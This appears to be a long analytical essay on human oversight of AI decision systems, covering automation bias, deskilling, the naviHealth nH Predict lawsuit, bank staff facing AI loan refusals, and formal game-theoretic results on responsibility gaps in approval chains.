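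The screen can affect how an overseer sees her part in a decision. In the *Don't blame me* experiment, 274 people with presumably little experience of drones watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, the participants rated their own responsibility, their influence on the crash and their knowledge of the situation.

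Participants with a single available action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash than the others did. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no measurable difference. People with one action also decided faster and more accurately, but this is weak evidence about their judgement, because that action was always correct in the first nine rounds. They rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

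The insurer's reviewer, with her one figure and one button, is in a similar position. If she feels that the decision isn't hers, she has less reason to read the notes. But the experiment did not test whether that feeling makes people check less, and it measured what people felt after a simulated crash with no real consequences. Feeling in charge may not be enough to keep someone attentive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Most respondents accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control.

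Reviewers don't lose interest in checking immediately. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check 82 AI-graded exam answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to recheck every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had no track record on which to base trust in the system, and 20 minutes was too short to build one. A reviewer in her third year with the same software has a track record to rely on and has experienced a good deal of frustration, both of which could lead her to check less.

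When a doctor leaves notes unread, there is a responsibility gap only if the design of the job is to blame rather than that doctor's carelessness. To find out which, the insurer has to compare reviewers, because a single missed error is not enough to tell.

### Losing the skill

Reviewers who have stopped checking could start again, unless they have also lost the skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill among operators of industrial plants in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Their employers relied on them to take over when the automation failed, but the automation left them little opportunity to practise.

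The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after it came into routine use. Sánchez reports that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies, and that the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

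The doctors may well have lost some of their skill or alertness, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it. The patients may have been different in the second period, or the doctors busier. Once AI was available for some examinations, those done without it may also have been a different mix of cases. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

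| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. That range just excludes a fall as steep as the one Budzyń and colleagues found, but it includes a fall of five percentage points.

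The two studies measure slightly different things, as Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them no larger than 5 mm. If skill fades first for the growths that are hardest to see, a count of larger polyps could miss the decline. The experienced doctors in Norway also did only about 180 examinations each with AI, far fewer than they would do over several years. Some evidence suggests the opposite effect in beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors' records, found that those who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it.

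So it is unclear whether AI erodes skill in colonoscopy, and the answer might not apply to an insurer. A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still guides the instrument and looks at the bowel wall herself, so she gets practice at every examination. The medical reviewer who approves a projection no longer estimates the length of a stay. Her skill is probably at greater risk than the endoscopists', but none of these studies measured skill in a job like hers.

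### When deferring to the system is the right choice

A reviewer who stops checking an accurate system may be doing what she should, which is how Collins reads the recruiters' results. The better system was right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better to approve all its recommendations. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters with the perfect predictor that its recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time, yet they still rejected about 15% of them. Collins thinks companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

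The objection is strong for decisions of this kind. On a yes-or-no question, an override improves the result only if the reviewer is more likely than not to be right when she disagrees with the system. If she is right with probability *h* on her own, the system is right with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that she is right in a disagreement is

$$\frac{h(1-q)}{h(1-q)+q(1-h)}$$

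For a recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time and a system that is right 85% of the time, this comes to about 32%. The actual recruiters did about as badly. They rejected roughly 26 of every 100 recommendations, and for accuracy to fall from 85% to 74%, they must have corrected 7 or 8 errors and replaced 18 or 19 right answers with wrong ones. This arithmetic is rough, and the same calculation for the weaker system implies that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe. The warning about accurate systems in Dell’Acqua's theoretical model rests partly on the assumption that people who make an effort are always right, and his recruiters were far less accurate than that.

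Medicine has similar cases. In a trial Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with over 100,000 women, AI-supported reading reduced the radiologists' workload by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under standard reading. Evidently, less human checking can go with better outcomes when the people in charge plan the reduction and measure the results.

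Deferring works less well when the system's errors cluster in cases that a person would judge better. In an invented example, the insurer has 1,000 files, and 50 of them depend on something missing from the software's data, such as whether the patient has stairs at home. The software is right on 98% of the other 950 files but only 40% of those 50. A practised reviewer is right on 86% of both kinds.

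| Who decides | Errors on 950 ordinary files | Errors on 50 unusual files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the software | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Always the reviewer | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| The software on ordinary files, the reviewer on unusual ones | 19 | 7 | 26 |

On average the reviewer is much less accurate than the software, but she can nearly halve its errors. To do so, she has to read enough of each file to notice the stairs and so recognise the 50 unusual ones, and she has to remain good at judging them. If her accuracy on the unusual files drops to the software's 40%, she also makes 30 errors there, and her review no longer reduces the total.

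The argument for deferring to the software fails because it ignores the reviewer's need for practice. Approving any one file unread is reasonable, since the approval is right about 95% of the time and skipping the review saves a quarter of an hour. But her skill comes from the files she worked through in earlier years, and she can't tell from any single approval what she loses by giving up that practice. A company that wants her to catch the unusual errors has to pay for her to practice on files it could safely have left to the software. If there are no such errors, or if she can't tell which files contain them, the company should save the money and stop calling her approval a safeguard.

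Deferring to a system also makes sense only if it is as accurate as the reviewer believes. Sánchez describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was already in use when an independent test gave it a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Staff who had stopped checking such a model would have struggled to discover how poorly it performed.

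A company can test whether reviewers still catch the AI's errors by using files whose right answer it already knows. It mixes these files into the reviewers' normal work, allows enough time for each, shows a wrong output on some of them, and withdraws them before any decision takes effect. If competent reviewers, and not just one careless person, override wrong outputs with a certain type of error no more often than they override right outputs, their approval does nothing to stop that type of error. The error then takes effect with no one able to intervene, unless someone else with authority would catch it within the intervention window. To find the cause, the company can give the same reviewers similar files without any AI output. If they judge these correctly, they have stopped checking, and if they do no better than chance, they lack the skill.

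## Staff who see the error but may not change the result

In the rehabilitation example, the case manager had the physiotherapist's note in time but not the medical training to judge it. Suppose the insurer replaces him with an experienced physiotherapist. On day 9 she sees that the patient cannot climb stairs, and she knows that six more days would probably be enough. She has both the competence and the information to stop the decision, but her screen shows the 14 days in grey, with no field for another number, so payment still ends on day 14.

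### How a company takes discretion away

She can still use what she knows to help the patient if she has the authority to change the number, or if she can get her reasons to someone with that authority before payment stops. A company can take away her authority without announcing it. It may buy software with no override button. It may keep the button but set a target for how far staff's results can differ from the software's, or discipline people who differ too often. It can also make the software's output the default, so that accepting it takes one click while changing it takes a form, a written justification and an awkward conversation with a manager.

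A default can discourage staff from objecting, though it looks harmless because it forbids nothing. The person who departs from it bears the whole burden, while the benefit goes to a patient or customer she may never see again. She will probably still object when she is certain and the stakes are high, but otherwise accept the default.

A bonus for short stays leaves a reviewer free to stop a decision, but discipline is harder to classify. If a company grants a right on paper and dismisses people who use it for good reasons, it doesn't really recognise that right, and its staff lack authority. Staff still have authority if using the right only means sitting through an unpleasant meeting. The best guide is what happened to the last few people who used it.

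### Bank staff who explain refusals they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems they had used for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group the study calls management, which included two crew members at a chain whose work a scheduling system assigned. Lee and colleagues sorted the systems into three roles:

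| Role of the system | Where they found it | Who issues the decision | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician | Decide, and answer for the decision |
| Arbiter | Finance | The system | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Management | The system, by setting what everyone expects | Follow the output or justify departing from it |

They use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for an arrangement in which workers remain accountable for outcomes even though authority over them has shifted partly or fully to the AI system. It was clearest at the banks, where software approved or refused loans and staff told customers the result. One banker said that customers ask her, not the system, why they were refused. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other was refused, and he could only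 tell the second that he was sorry.

Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. Their experience suggested that the refusals did not fully reflect those circumstances, but the system gave them few ways to record such an exception or change the result. If they were right, the managers had relevant knowledge that the banks did not use.

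Bank staff wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. Lee and colleagues recommend explanations that staff can pass on, and a way to override or repair a decision when staff have information the system lacks. An explanation may help the customer with her next application, but it leaves a wrong refusal in place.

In the management group, the hiring system's recommendation was in effect the default. A recruiting director could formally choose someone else, but he said that his team usually went with the AI's recommendation and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

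These interviews are good evidence of how such arrangements work from the inside, but weak evidence of how common they are. All the arbiter systems were in finance, so Lee and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the role from those of banking. They recruited through university mailing lists and flyers, and did not interview customers, system designers or the people who run the organisations. The interviews show that front-line staff could do little, but not that nobody at the bank could have stepped in. A credit committee, for example, may have had the power to reverse a refusal without these staff knowing how to reach it.

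### The 1% target at naviHealth

A much larger case concerns naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation stays for people with Medicare Advantage, the publicly funded private insurance that covers mainly Americans over 65. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in a 2023 series, available on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, projects how long a patient will need to stay by comparing her with a database of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager runs the software, follows the patient's progress and recommends either more days or an end to payment. A naviHealth physician then decides.

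According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the projected days. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If *p* is the projected stay of each patient and *a* the actual one, she had to keep

$$\sum a \le 1.01\sum p$$

One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a projected stay of 17 days. If his projection was typical, the 27 stays would total 459 days, and the target allowed fewer than five more days. Keeping one patient an extra week would have exceeded the target unless another patient left early. Patients who soon went back to hospital counted as short stays, which lowered the total and allowed other patients to stay longer.

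So the target allowed longer stays, but it gave each case manager very few extra days, which chance alone could easily use up. Suppose the projections are right on average, but individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of about eight days (an invented figure). The total for 27 unrelated patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, and a case manager would miss the 1% target for such a group about 46% of the time without having done anything wrong.

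naviHealth told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures of performance, and that nobody applied it to the care of an individual patient. With many thousands of patients, chance largely averages out, and the figure shows whether stays in general follow the projections. For a single case manager it mostly shows how lucky she was with her patients, and the safest way to meet it is to ask for fewer extensions. The documents support the staff's account here, since the target appeared in a case manager's own performance goals, and a presentation tracked case managers against it month by month.

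Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that her supervisors held her personally to the target. naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. One of her patients, a 78-year-old man, could not manage the stairs at home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. It seemed to Lynch that Medicare's rules did not support a longer stay for him, so the software may not have been the only obstacle.

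Referring a case to a physician did not always help either. In 2021, staff complained that physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although staff had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one physician was not necessarily reading everything staff wrote. A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents. If the supervisor was right, the case managers recorded what they knew without affecting the decision.

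### The lawsuit and the company's denial

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals, set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for the target and the discipline, so it does not confirm them independently.

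The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on their belief that patients win over 90% of appeals. But that percentage covers only the refusals that patients appeal. The complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, a figure from another insurance market. If both numbers were right, patients would appeal about 2 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 1.8 of those appeals, leaving the other 998 refusals untested. The true error rate could be far below 90% and still be much too high.

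UnitedHealth has denied the central claims from the start. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that the company did not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that the lawsuit had "no merit". The company told STAT that medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, based on Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again denies that the company limited its employees' discretion or disciplined them for deviating.

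No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. But it required UnitedHealth to hand over records since November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such stays. These records should show what happened to staff who asked for more days much better than the interviews do.

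The case is still at an early stage, given how long it has been running. The court has not approved a class, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

UnitedHealth could win on the question of who decided and still have had responsibility gaps. If a physician made every refusal herself but never read the case manager's reasons, she lacked information held by someone with no authority to change the result. The company's statement that physicians decide and the staff's complaint that nobody listened to them could both be true.

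### Who takes the blame and where complaints end up

Lynch told STAT that some family members screamed at her and she got used to telling them she was just a messenger. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who take the blame in this way "moral crumple zones". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases in which others wrongly hold a person responsible for an action despite that person's limited control over the automated system behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human.

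Having to explain a decision is not enough to put someone in a moral crumple zone. The bankers had to face disappointed customers, but Lee and colleagues do not report that anyone punished them for the refusals. By Lynch's account, her position at naviHealth came closer. Her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing and asked whether she had found out why. She had not made the refusals and often agreed with the patients, but she had the impression that managers thought she could have prevented the appeals by explaining the refusals better.

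In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or system and cuts off feedback from the people affected, so that their reactions cannot change how it works. A customer who argues with a banker about a loan faces an accountability sink if the banker can neither change the result nor pass on the objection. The customer may then blame the banker, while the people who set the rule never hear the complaint.

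Some complaints did get through at naviHealth. Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, which could reverse a refusal, and supervisors knew how many days appeals had added to stays. But a successful appeal might gain a patient only a few days before the next refusal. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third. He came home with a fever and by the next day was in hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. A case manager told STAT that supervisors treated appeals as a cost. naviHealth said it asked patients about their reasons for appealing in order to improve its services. The difference matters because a company can learn about its projections from an appeal only if someone treats it as possible evidence of an error.

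### When staff should not have the last word

Staff would not necessarily decide better if they had more freedom. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study apparently made the results worse when they overruled the more accurate system. People also depart from a system for reasons unrelated to its errors. One crew member told Lee and colleagues that his team disliked the schedule, so they followed it for a while after each inspection and then went back to doing what they wanted. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

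A further problem in rehabilitation is that nursing homes may earn more from longer stays. STAT reports that some used to keep patients as long as possible, and that many experts think those patients are often better off at home. One former care coordinator supported the use of nH Predict for that reason. A case manager who always sided with the nursing home would sometimes waste money and keep people where they are more likely to catch an infection.

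Whether a company should allow an override depends on what the mistakes cost as well as on how often staff are right. If a justified override gains *G* and an unjustified one loses *L*, overrides are worth allowing when the share *r* of justified ones satisfies

$$r > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose six extra days of rehabilitation cost $3,000 and prevent a fall that would cost $20,000 to treat. A justified extension saves $17,000 and an unjustified one loses $3,000, so extensions save money on average if staff are right more than 15% of the time. If a bank makes $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on one that is not, the threshold is 91%. These figures are invented, and the bank's calculation leaves out what the loan is worth to the customer. But they illustrate why a bank could reasonably be much stricter about overrides than an insurer, even if its staff had equally good judgement.

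Few companies can calculate *r* from their existing records. If a bank never lets its staff reverse a refusal, it never learns whether the customers it refused would have repaid. The two branch managers may have been right about the bankruptcies, but neither they nor the bank could know. The bank could find out by granting a random sample of the exceptions its staff ask for, capping the size of these loans, and comparing repayments with those on ordinary loans. Until it does something like this, it has no evidence that forbidding overrides is better than allowing them.

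### Overriding, halting and referring upward

A company that doubts its staff's judgement can give them one of two weaker rights instead of a right to override. A right to refer upward lets a case manager ask someone else to decide, but the output takes effect in the meantime. A right to halt also lets her stop the output from taking effect until that person has decided. If the physiotherapist in the example refers the patient's case on day 13 and the medical reviewer gets to it on day 16, the patient is already at home. If she can halt the decision, payment continues for two days and the reviewer decides while the patient is still in the centre.

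Halting therefore lengthens the intervention window, and the physiotherapist only has to recognise that something is wrong, without knowing whether the patient needs 18 days or 20. Halting suits people who, like the first case manager, know the facts of a case but not the right answer.

Letting staff halt a decision works only if waiting does less harm than the decision itself. If they halt a decision to stop paying for a patient's care, the patient stays in care. Halting a loan refusal still leaves the customer without a loan, so the banker needs a quick answer from someone who can grant it. Each halt also adds work for the person who has to decide, and if she has three minutes per file, she may well confirm the original output without reading the reasons for the objection. The company should therefore require her to respond to the objection itself.

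A company can also give staff a right that falls between a full override and a halt, by letting them change results only in the direction in which mistakes do less harm. naviHealth moved towards this in November 2023. Until then, its front-line clinicians, mostly nurses and therapists, were barred from approving rehabilitation for certain groups, including most people who already lived in nursing homes, and had to send those requests to a physician. Two current or former employees told STAT that physicians almost always refused these requests. naviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its refusal rates. The change gave the clinicians more freedom to approve care, while only physicians could refuse it. The company said an internal review had prompted the change, but STAT reports no data on whether the decisions improved.

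A company can test whether its rules leave no one able to intervene by having independent experts review a sample of finished cases. The experts look for wrong outputs that front-line staff recognised while there was still time to intervene. They should include cases in which staff kept quiet, because people who expect punishment stop objecting. For each wrong output, they ask whether staff could have changed or halted it without risking their pay or their job, and whether anyone with the authority to change it received their reasons in time to act. If both answers are no, and nobody else with authority had the competence and information to stop the decision in time, no one was able to intervene.

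## Approval chains in which no one can prevent the outcome alone

Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation example now lets its physiotherapist request extra days. It pays for them only if the AI system and then the medical reviewer approve the request. If the AI system refuses, the request ends, and nobody can reopen it before payment stops. The reviewer has all the time and skill she needs and reads every note that reaches her. But because the insurer requires both approvals, a patient who needs six more days can still lose them without anyone being able to prevent it.

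### Who could have guaranteed a different result

Counterfactual responsibility is a strict test of who could have prevented an outcome. A participant has it if, at some point on the way to the outcome, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The idea comes from the principle of alternative possibilities, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969. The principle holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

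A request for more days can go three ways:

| AI system | Reviewer | Result | Counterfactually responsible if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | The insurer pays | AI system and reviewer |
| Approves | Refuses | The insurer does not pay | Reviewer |
| Refuses | Has no say | The insurer does not pay | No one |

Payment requires approval from both the AI system and the reviewer, so either could have refused and prevented the insurer from paying for days the patient doesn't need. When the AI system refuses, the reviewer has no decision to make. The AI system could have approved the request, but that would not have guaranteed payment, because the reviewer might then have refused. Only a reviewer who refuses after the AI system has approved could have secured payment on her own.

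An AI system can be a participant because the definition concerns only what each participant had the power to prevent. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that legal and moral responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers for now.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) gives the example of clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a board and the governor must both support a petition, and the board decides first. If the board turns down an innocent prisoner, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have saved the prisoner alone either, because the governor might have said no. If the board supports the petition and the governor rejects it, the governor is counterfactually responsible, because the governor could have prevented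 the execution by approving the petition. If the governor decides first, these roles are reversed.

Still, answering in order helps. If the AI system and the reviewer answered at the same time, without knowing each other's answer, every wrongful refusal would leave a gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, the right order closes the gap. Three dancers, a woman and two men, each pick a costume, and the team is out of the competition unless the woman matches one of the men. If they all pick independently, none of them can guarantee a match. If the woman picks last, she can guarantee one, so she alone is responsible for a failure. No order fully closes the gap in the clemency and insurer cases, because whoever goes first can end the matter by refusing.

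Companies often add another approval after a costly mistake, which makes this kind of gap more common. Suppose each step wrongly refuses 5% of valid requests, independently of the others. With two steps, the insurer wrongly refuses 9.75% of valid requests, and about half of those refusals leave no one responsible. With four steps, it wrongly refuses 18.5%, and 77% of those refusals leave no one responsible, because only the last step can guarantee payment. The insurer could instead pay if either participant approves. The gap would then move to wrongful payments, which cost the insurer money but don't send anyone home too early.

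### Someone who can settle it either way

Naumov and Tao prove that when the only outcomes are yes and no and everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps of this kind if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship." This means that every possible course of events passes through a point where one participant, the dictator, can guarantee either outcome. The dictator need not be the same participant each time.

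An elected dictatorship has no responsibility gaps. The dictator could have brought about the opposite result, and so is responsible for whichever result follows.

Nothing else works because the first participant who can guarantee any result for a request must be able to guarantee both payment and refusal. If she can at first guarantee only a refusal, nobody else can guarantee payment while she steers towards refusal, and the others can act so that she never gains that power herself. The request can then end in a refusal that no one could have prevented alone. At the insurer, the first participant who can guarantee a result is the AI system, which can guarantee a refusal but not a payment.

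An elected dictatorship can look democratic. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a matter herself or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. The dean, but never a committee member, is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled the matter either way herself.

The theorem's notion of a dictator is too broad for a company in two respects. A claims director qualifies if she is allowed to decide any request herself, even when she gets thousands a week and has no time to read them. An AI system also qualifies. If the insurer let its AI system decide every request without review, the procedure would be an elected dictatorship and have no gap in Naumov and Tao's sense, although no person could stop any of the system's decisions. To close a responsibility gap in the enterprise sense, the dictator has to be a person or a body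 with enough time to decide.

The theorem also fails when there is a third possible outcome. Suppose the AI system rules out one of three outcomes (pay, refuse or ask for more documents) and the reviewer picks one of the other two. She could always have prevented the outcome that occurs, so there is no gap, yet nobody is a dictator. But she may still be unable to get the right outcome. If the AI system has ruled out payment, she can only refuse or ask for more documents.

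### A decider who lacks the facts

The insurer can make the reviewer a dictator by sending her every request and letting her reverse the AI system's refusals as well as its approvals. But suppose her screen shows only a diagnosis, an age and the AI system's answer. Two requests can then look identical to her even though one patient needs six more days and the other doesn't. She decides whether the insurer pays, but she can't tell which patient needs the days, so if she gives both requests the same answer, she will be wrong about one of them.

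Naumov and Tao use drawing straws to illustrate the problem. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. He has a strategy for getting the long straw, because one of his two choices is certain to produce it, but he doesn't know which. It would be odd to blame him for drawing the short one. Naumov and Tao therefore hold that, when facts are hidden, someone is responsible only if she had a way to prevent the outcome and knew what it was. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) similarly requires that the strategy work in every situation the participant could not tell apart from the real one.

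The reviewer is in Bob's position. She is responsible for whether the insurer paid, but if it made the wrong choice, she had no way of knowing how to prevent the mistake. The responsibility gap therefore returns even though she has complete authority.

When some facts are hidden, Naumov and Tao no longer have a single condition that separates procedures with gaps from those without. A procedure has no gap if every course of events passes through someone who knows how to guarantee either result. Some procedures without gaps don't meet this condition, but in all of them every course of events passes through someone who knows how to guarantee one result and has the power to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how. Meeting this weaker condition does not rule out a gap. If Bob may also give up instead of drawing, he knows how to lose and has the power to win, but nobody is responsible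 if he draws the wrong straw. The insurer's safest option is to give the reviewer authority over both results and the facts she needs to choose between them.

### Checking a procedure for gaps

How hard it is to find gaps depends on how a company writes down its procedure. If the company lists every possible course of events, a computer can check the list in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. But each yes-or-no step can double the length of the list, so five steps produce at most 32 courses, while 20 can produce over a million.

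A company can avoid the long list by writing the procedure as a logical formula. Jiang and Naumov studied how hard the check is in that form. Let *n* participants act once each in a fixed order, let *v*ᵢ be the choice of participant *i*, and let γ be true when the outcome is acceptable. The procedure has no gap if

$$\forall v_1\ldots\forall v_n\Big[\neg\gamma(v_1,\ldots,v_n)\to\bigvee_{i}\exists v'_i\,\forall v'_{i+1}\ldots\forall v'_n\;\gamma(v_1,\ldots,v_{i-1},v'_i,\ldots,v'_n)\Big]$$

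An approval chain has no responsibility gap if, for every way things can go wrong, some participant had a choice that would have led to an acceptable outcome whatever the later participants did. This condition has three layers: "for every", "there is" and "for every" again. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking it is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem with these three layers. Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking that no harm ever has more than one responsible participant is Π₂-complete, which is one layer easier. Surprisingly, checking both properties together is also only Π₂-complete.

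An insurer with two approvals, or even five, can check for responsibility gaps by listing every course the process could take in a spreadsheet. This becomes difficult in automated workflows where dozens of steps interact. A company that cannot check such a workflow can still rule out a gap by designing it so that every course ends with one person who can decide the outcome.

### Two people who can each prevent the harm

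A procedure without gaps has at least one responsible participant for every harm, but that participant may make a mistake. So in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) propose "peer *k*-oversight", which requires that for every harm, at least *k* participants could each have prevented it. They present two-oversight as protection against a single rogue participant. It is closely related to separation of duty, the security principle that different people should carry out crucial steps of a process.

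One method keeps the steps of a procedure the same and changes only who controls each step. In one example, three factories take turns dumping waste, and each can choose between two of three lakes. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. If one company controls the first two factories and another controls the third, fish can die even though neither company could have prevented it on its own. If one company controls the last two factories instead, the responsibility gap disappears, because that company can always respond safely to the first factory's choice.

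To find out whether *k*-oversight is possible, the method gives every point in the procedure a number. Points from which harm is inevitable get 0, points from which a single wrong step can make harm inevitable get 1, and so on. If the number at the start is at least *k*, the method puts participant 1 in charge of all the points numbered 1, participant 2 in charge of those numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. No step lowers the number by more than one, so every route to harm passes through all these levels. At each level, the participant in charge could have chosen a step that didn't lower the number. *k* participants are therefore enough whenever *k*-oversight is possible. The method runs in polynomial time when the company has written out all the points of the procedure.

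In the insurer's original procedure, a wrongful payment takes two wrong steps, so the AI system and the reviewer provide two-oversight against it. A wrongful refusal takes only one wrong step. The insurer can get one-oversight against wrongful refusals by giving both approvals to the same party, for instance by letting the reviewer decide and treating the AI system's answer as advice. To get two-oversight, it would have to change the rule rather than just reassign the steps, for example by making either approval enough.

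The method assumes that participants know what has happened so far and which outcomes are harmful. It would therefore count the reviewer with the bare screen as able to prevent a wrong decision, even though she can't.

Peer oversight aims to make two participants responsible, but Jiang and Naumov treat this as a defect. They call it diffusion of responsibility and warn that each participant may leave the matter to the other, or blame the other afterwards. Which view is right depends on how people behave. Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each miss 10% of wrongful payments and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. Two-oversight gives both reviewers the power to prevent a harm, but the company still has to find out whether they use it.

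### The accountability horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that when AI systems are autonomous enough and form a feedback cycle with people, a company can't divide all the responsibility for an outcome among individuals according to what each could foresee. The insurer would have such a cycle if its AI system adjusted its projections in response to the reviewer's overrides and she adjusted her overrides in response to its projections.

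They set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility:

- Attributability: only participants whose actions affected the outcome may bear a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share may exceed the probability with which that participant could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share must reach some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

For each AI system, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the smallest such product among the AI systems in feedback cycles with people. They argue that each cycle has some outcomes that no member, human or artificial, can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. By attributability, only members of the cycle can bear responsibility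 for these outcomes. If the smallest cycle has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when

$$\Lambda>1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Completeness, the requirement that responsibility be fully assigned, fails beyond a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon. In their example of a hypothetical trading firm, the smallest cycle has three members and Λ is 0.621, so the shares can add up to as much as 1.137 and responsibility can be fully assigned. If Λ rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one.

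Attributability, the foreseeability bound and completeness are enough to produce the contradiction without non-vacuity. The foreseeability bound is the hardest of these to accept. If two people could each have foreseen a harm with a probability of 40%, the bound allows them at most 80% of the responsibility between them, but a manager could reasonably hold each half responsible. The bound also makes the threshold rise with the size of the cycle, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. A company could therefore make responsibility easier to assign on paper by adding people who foresee very little.

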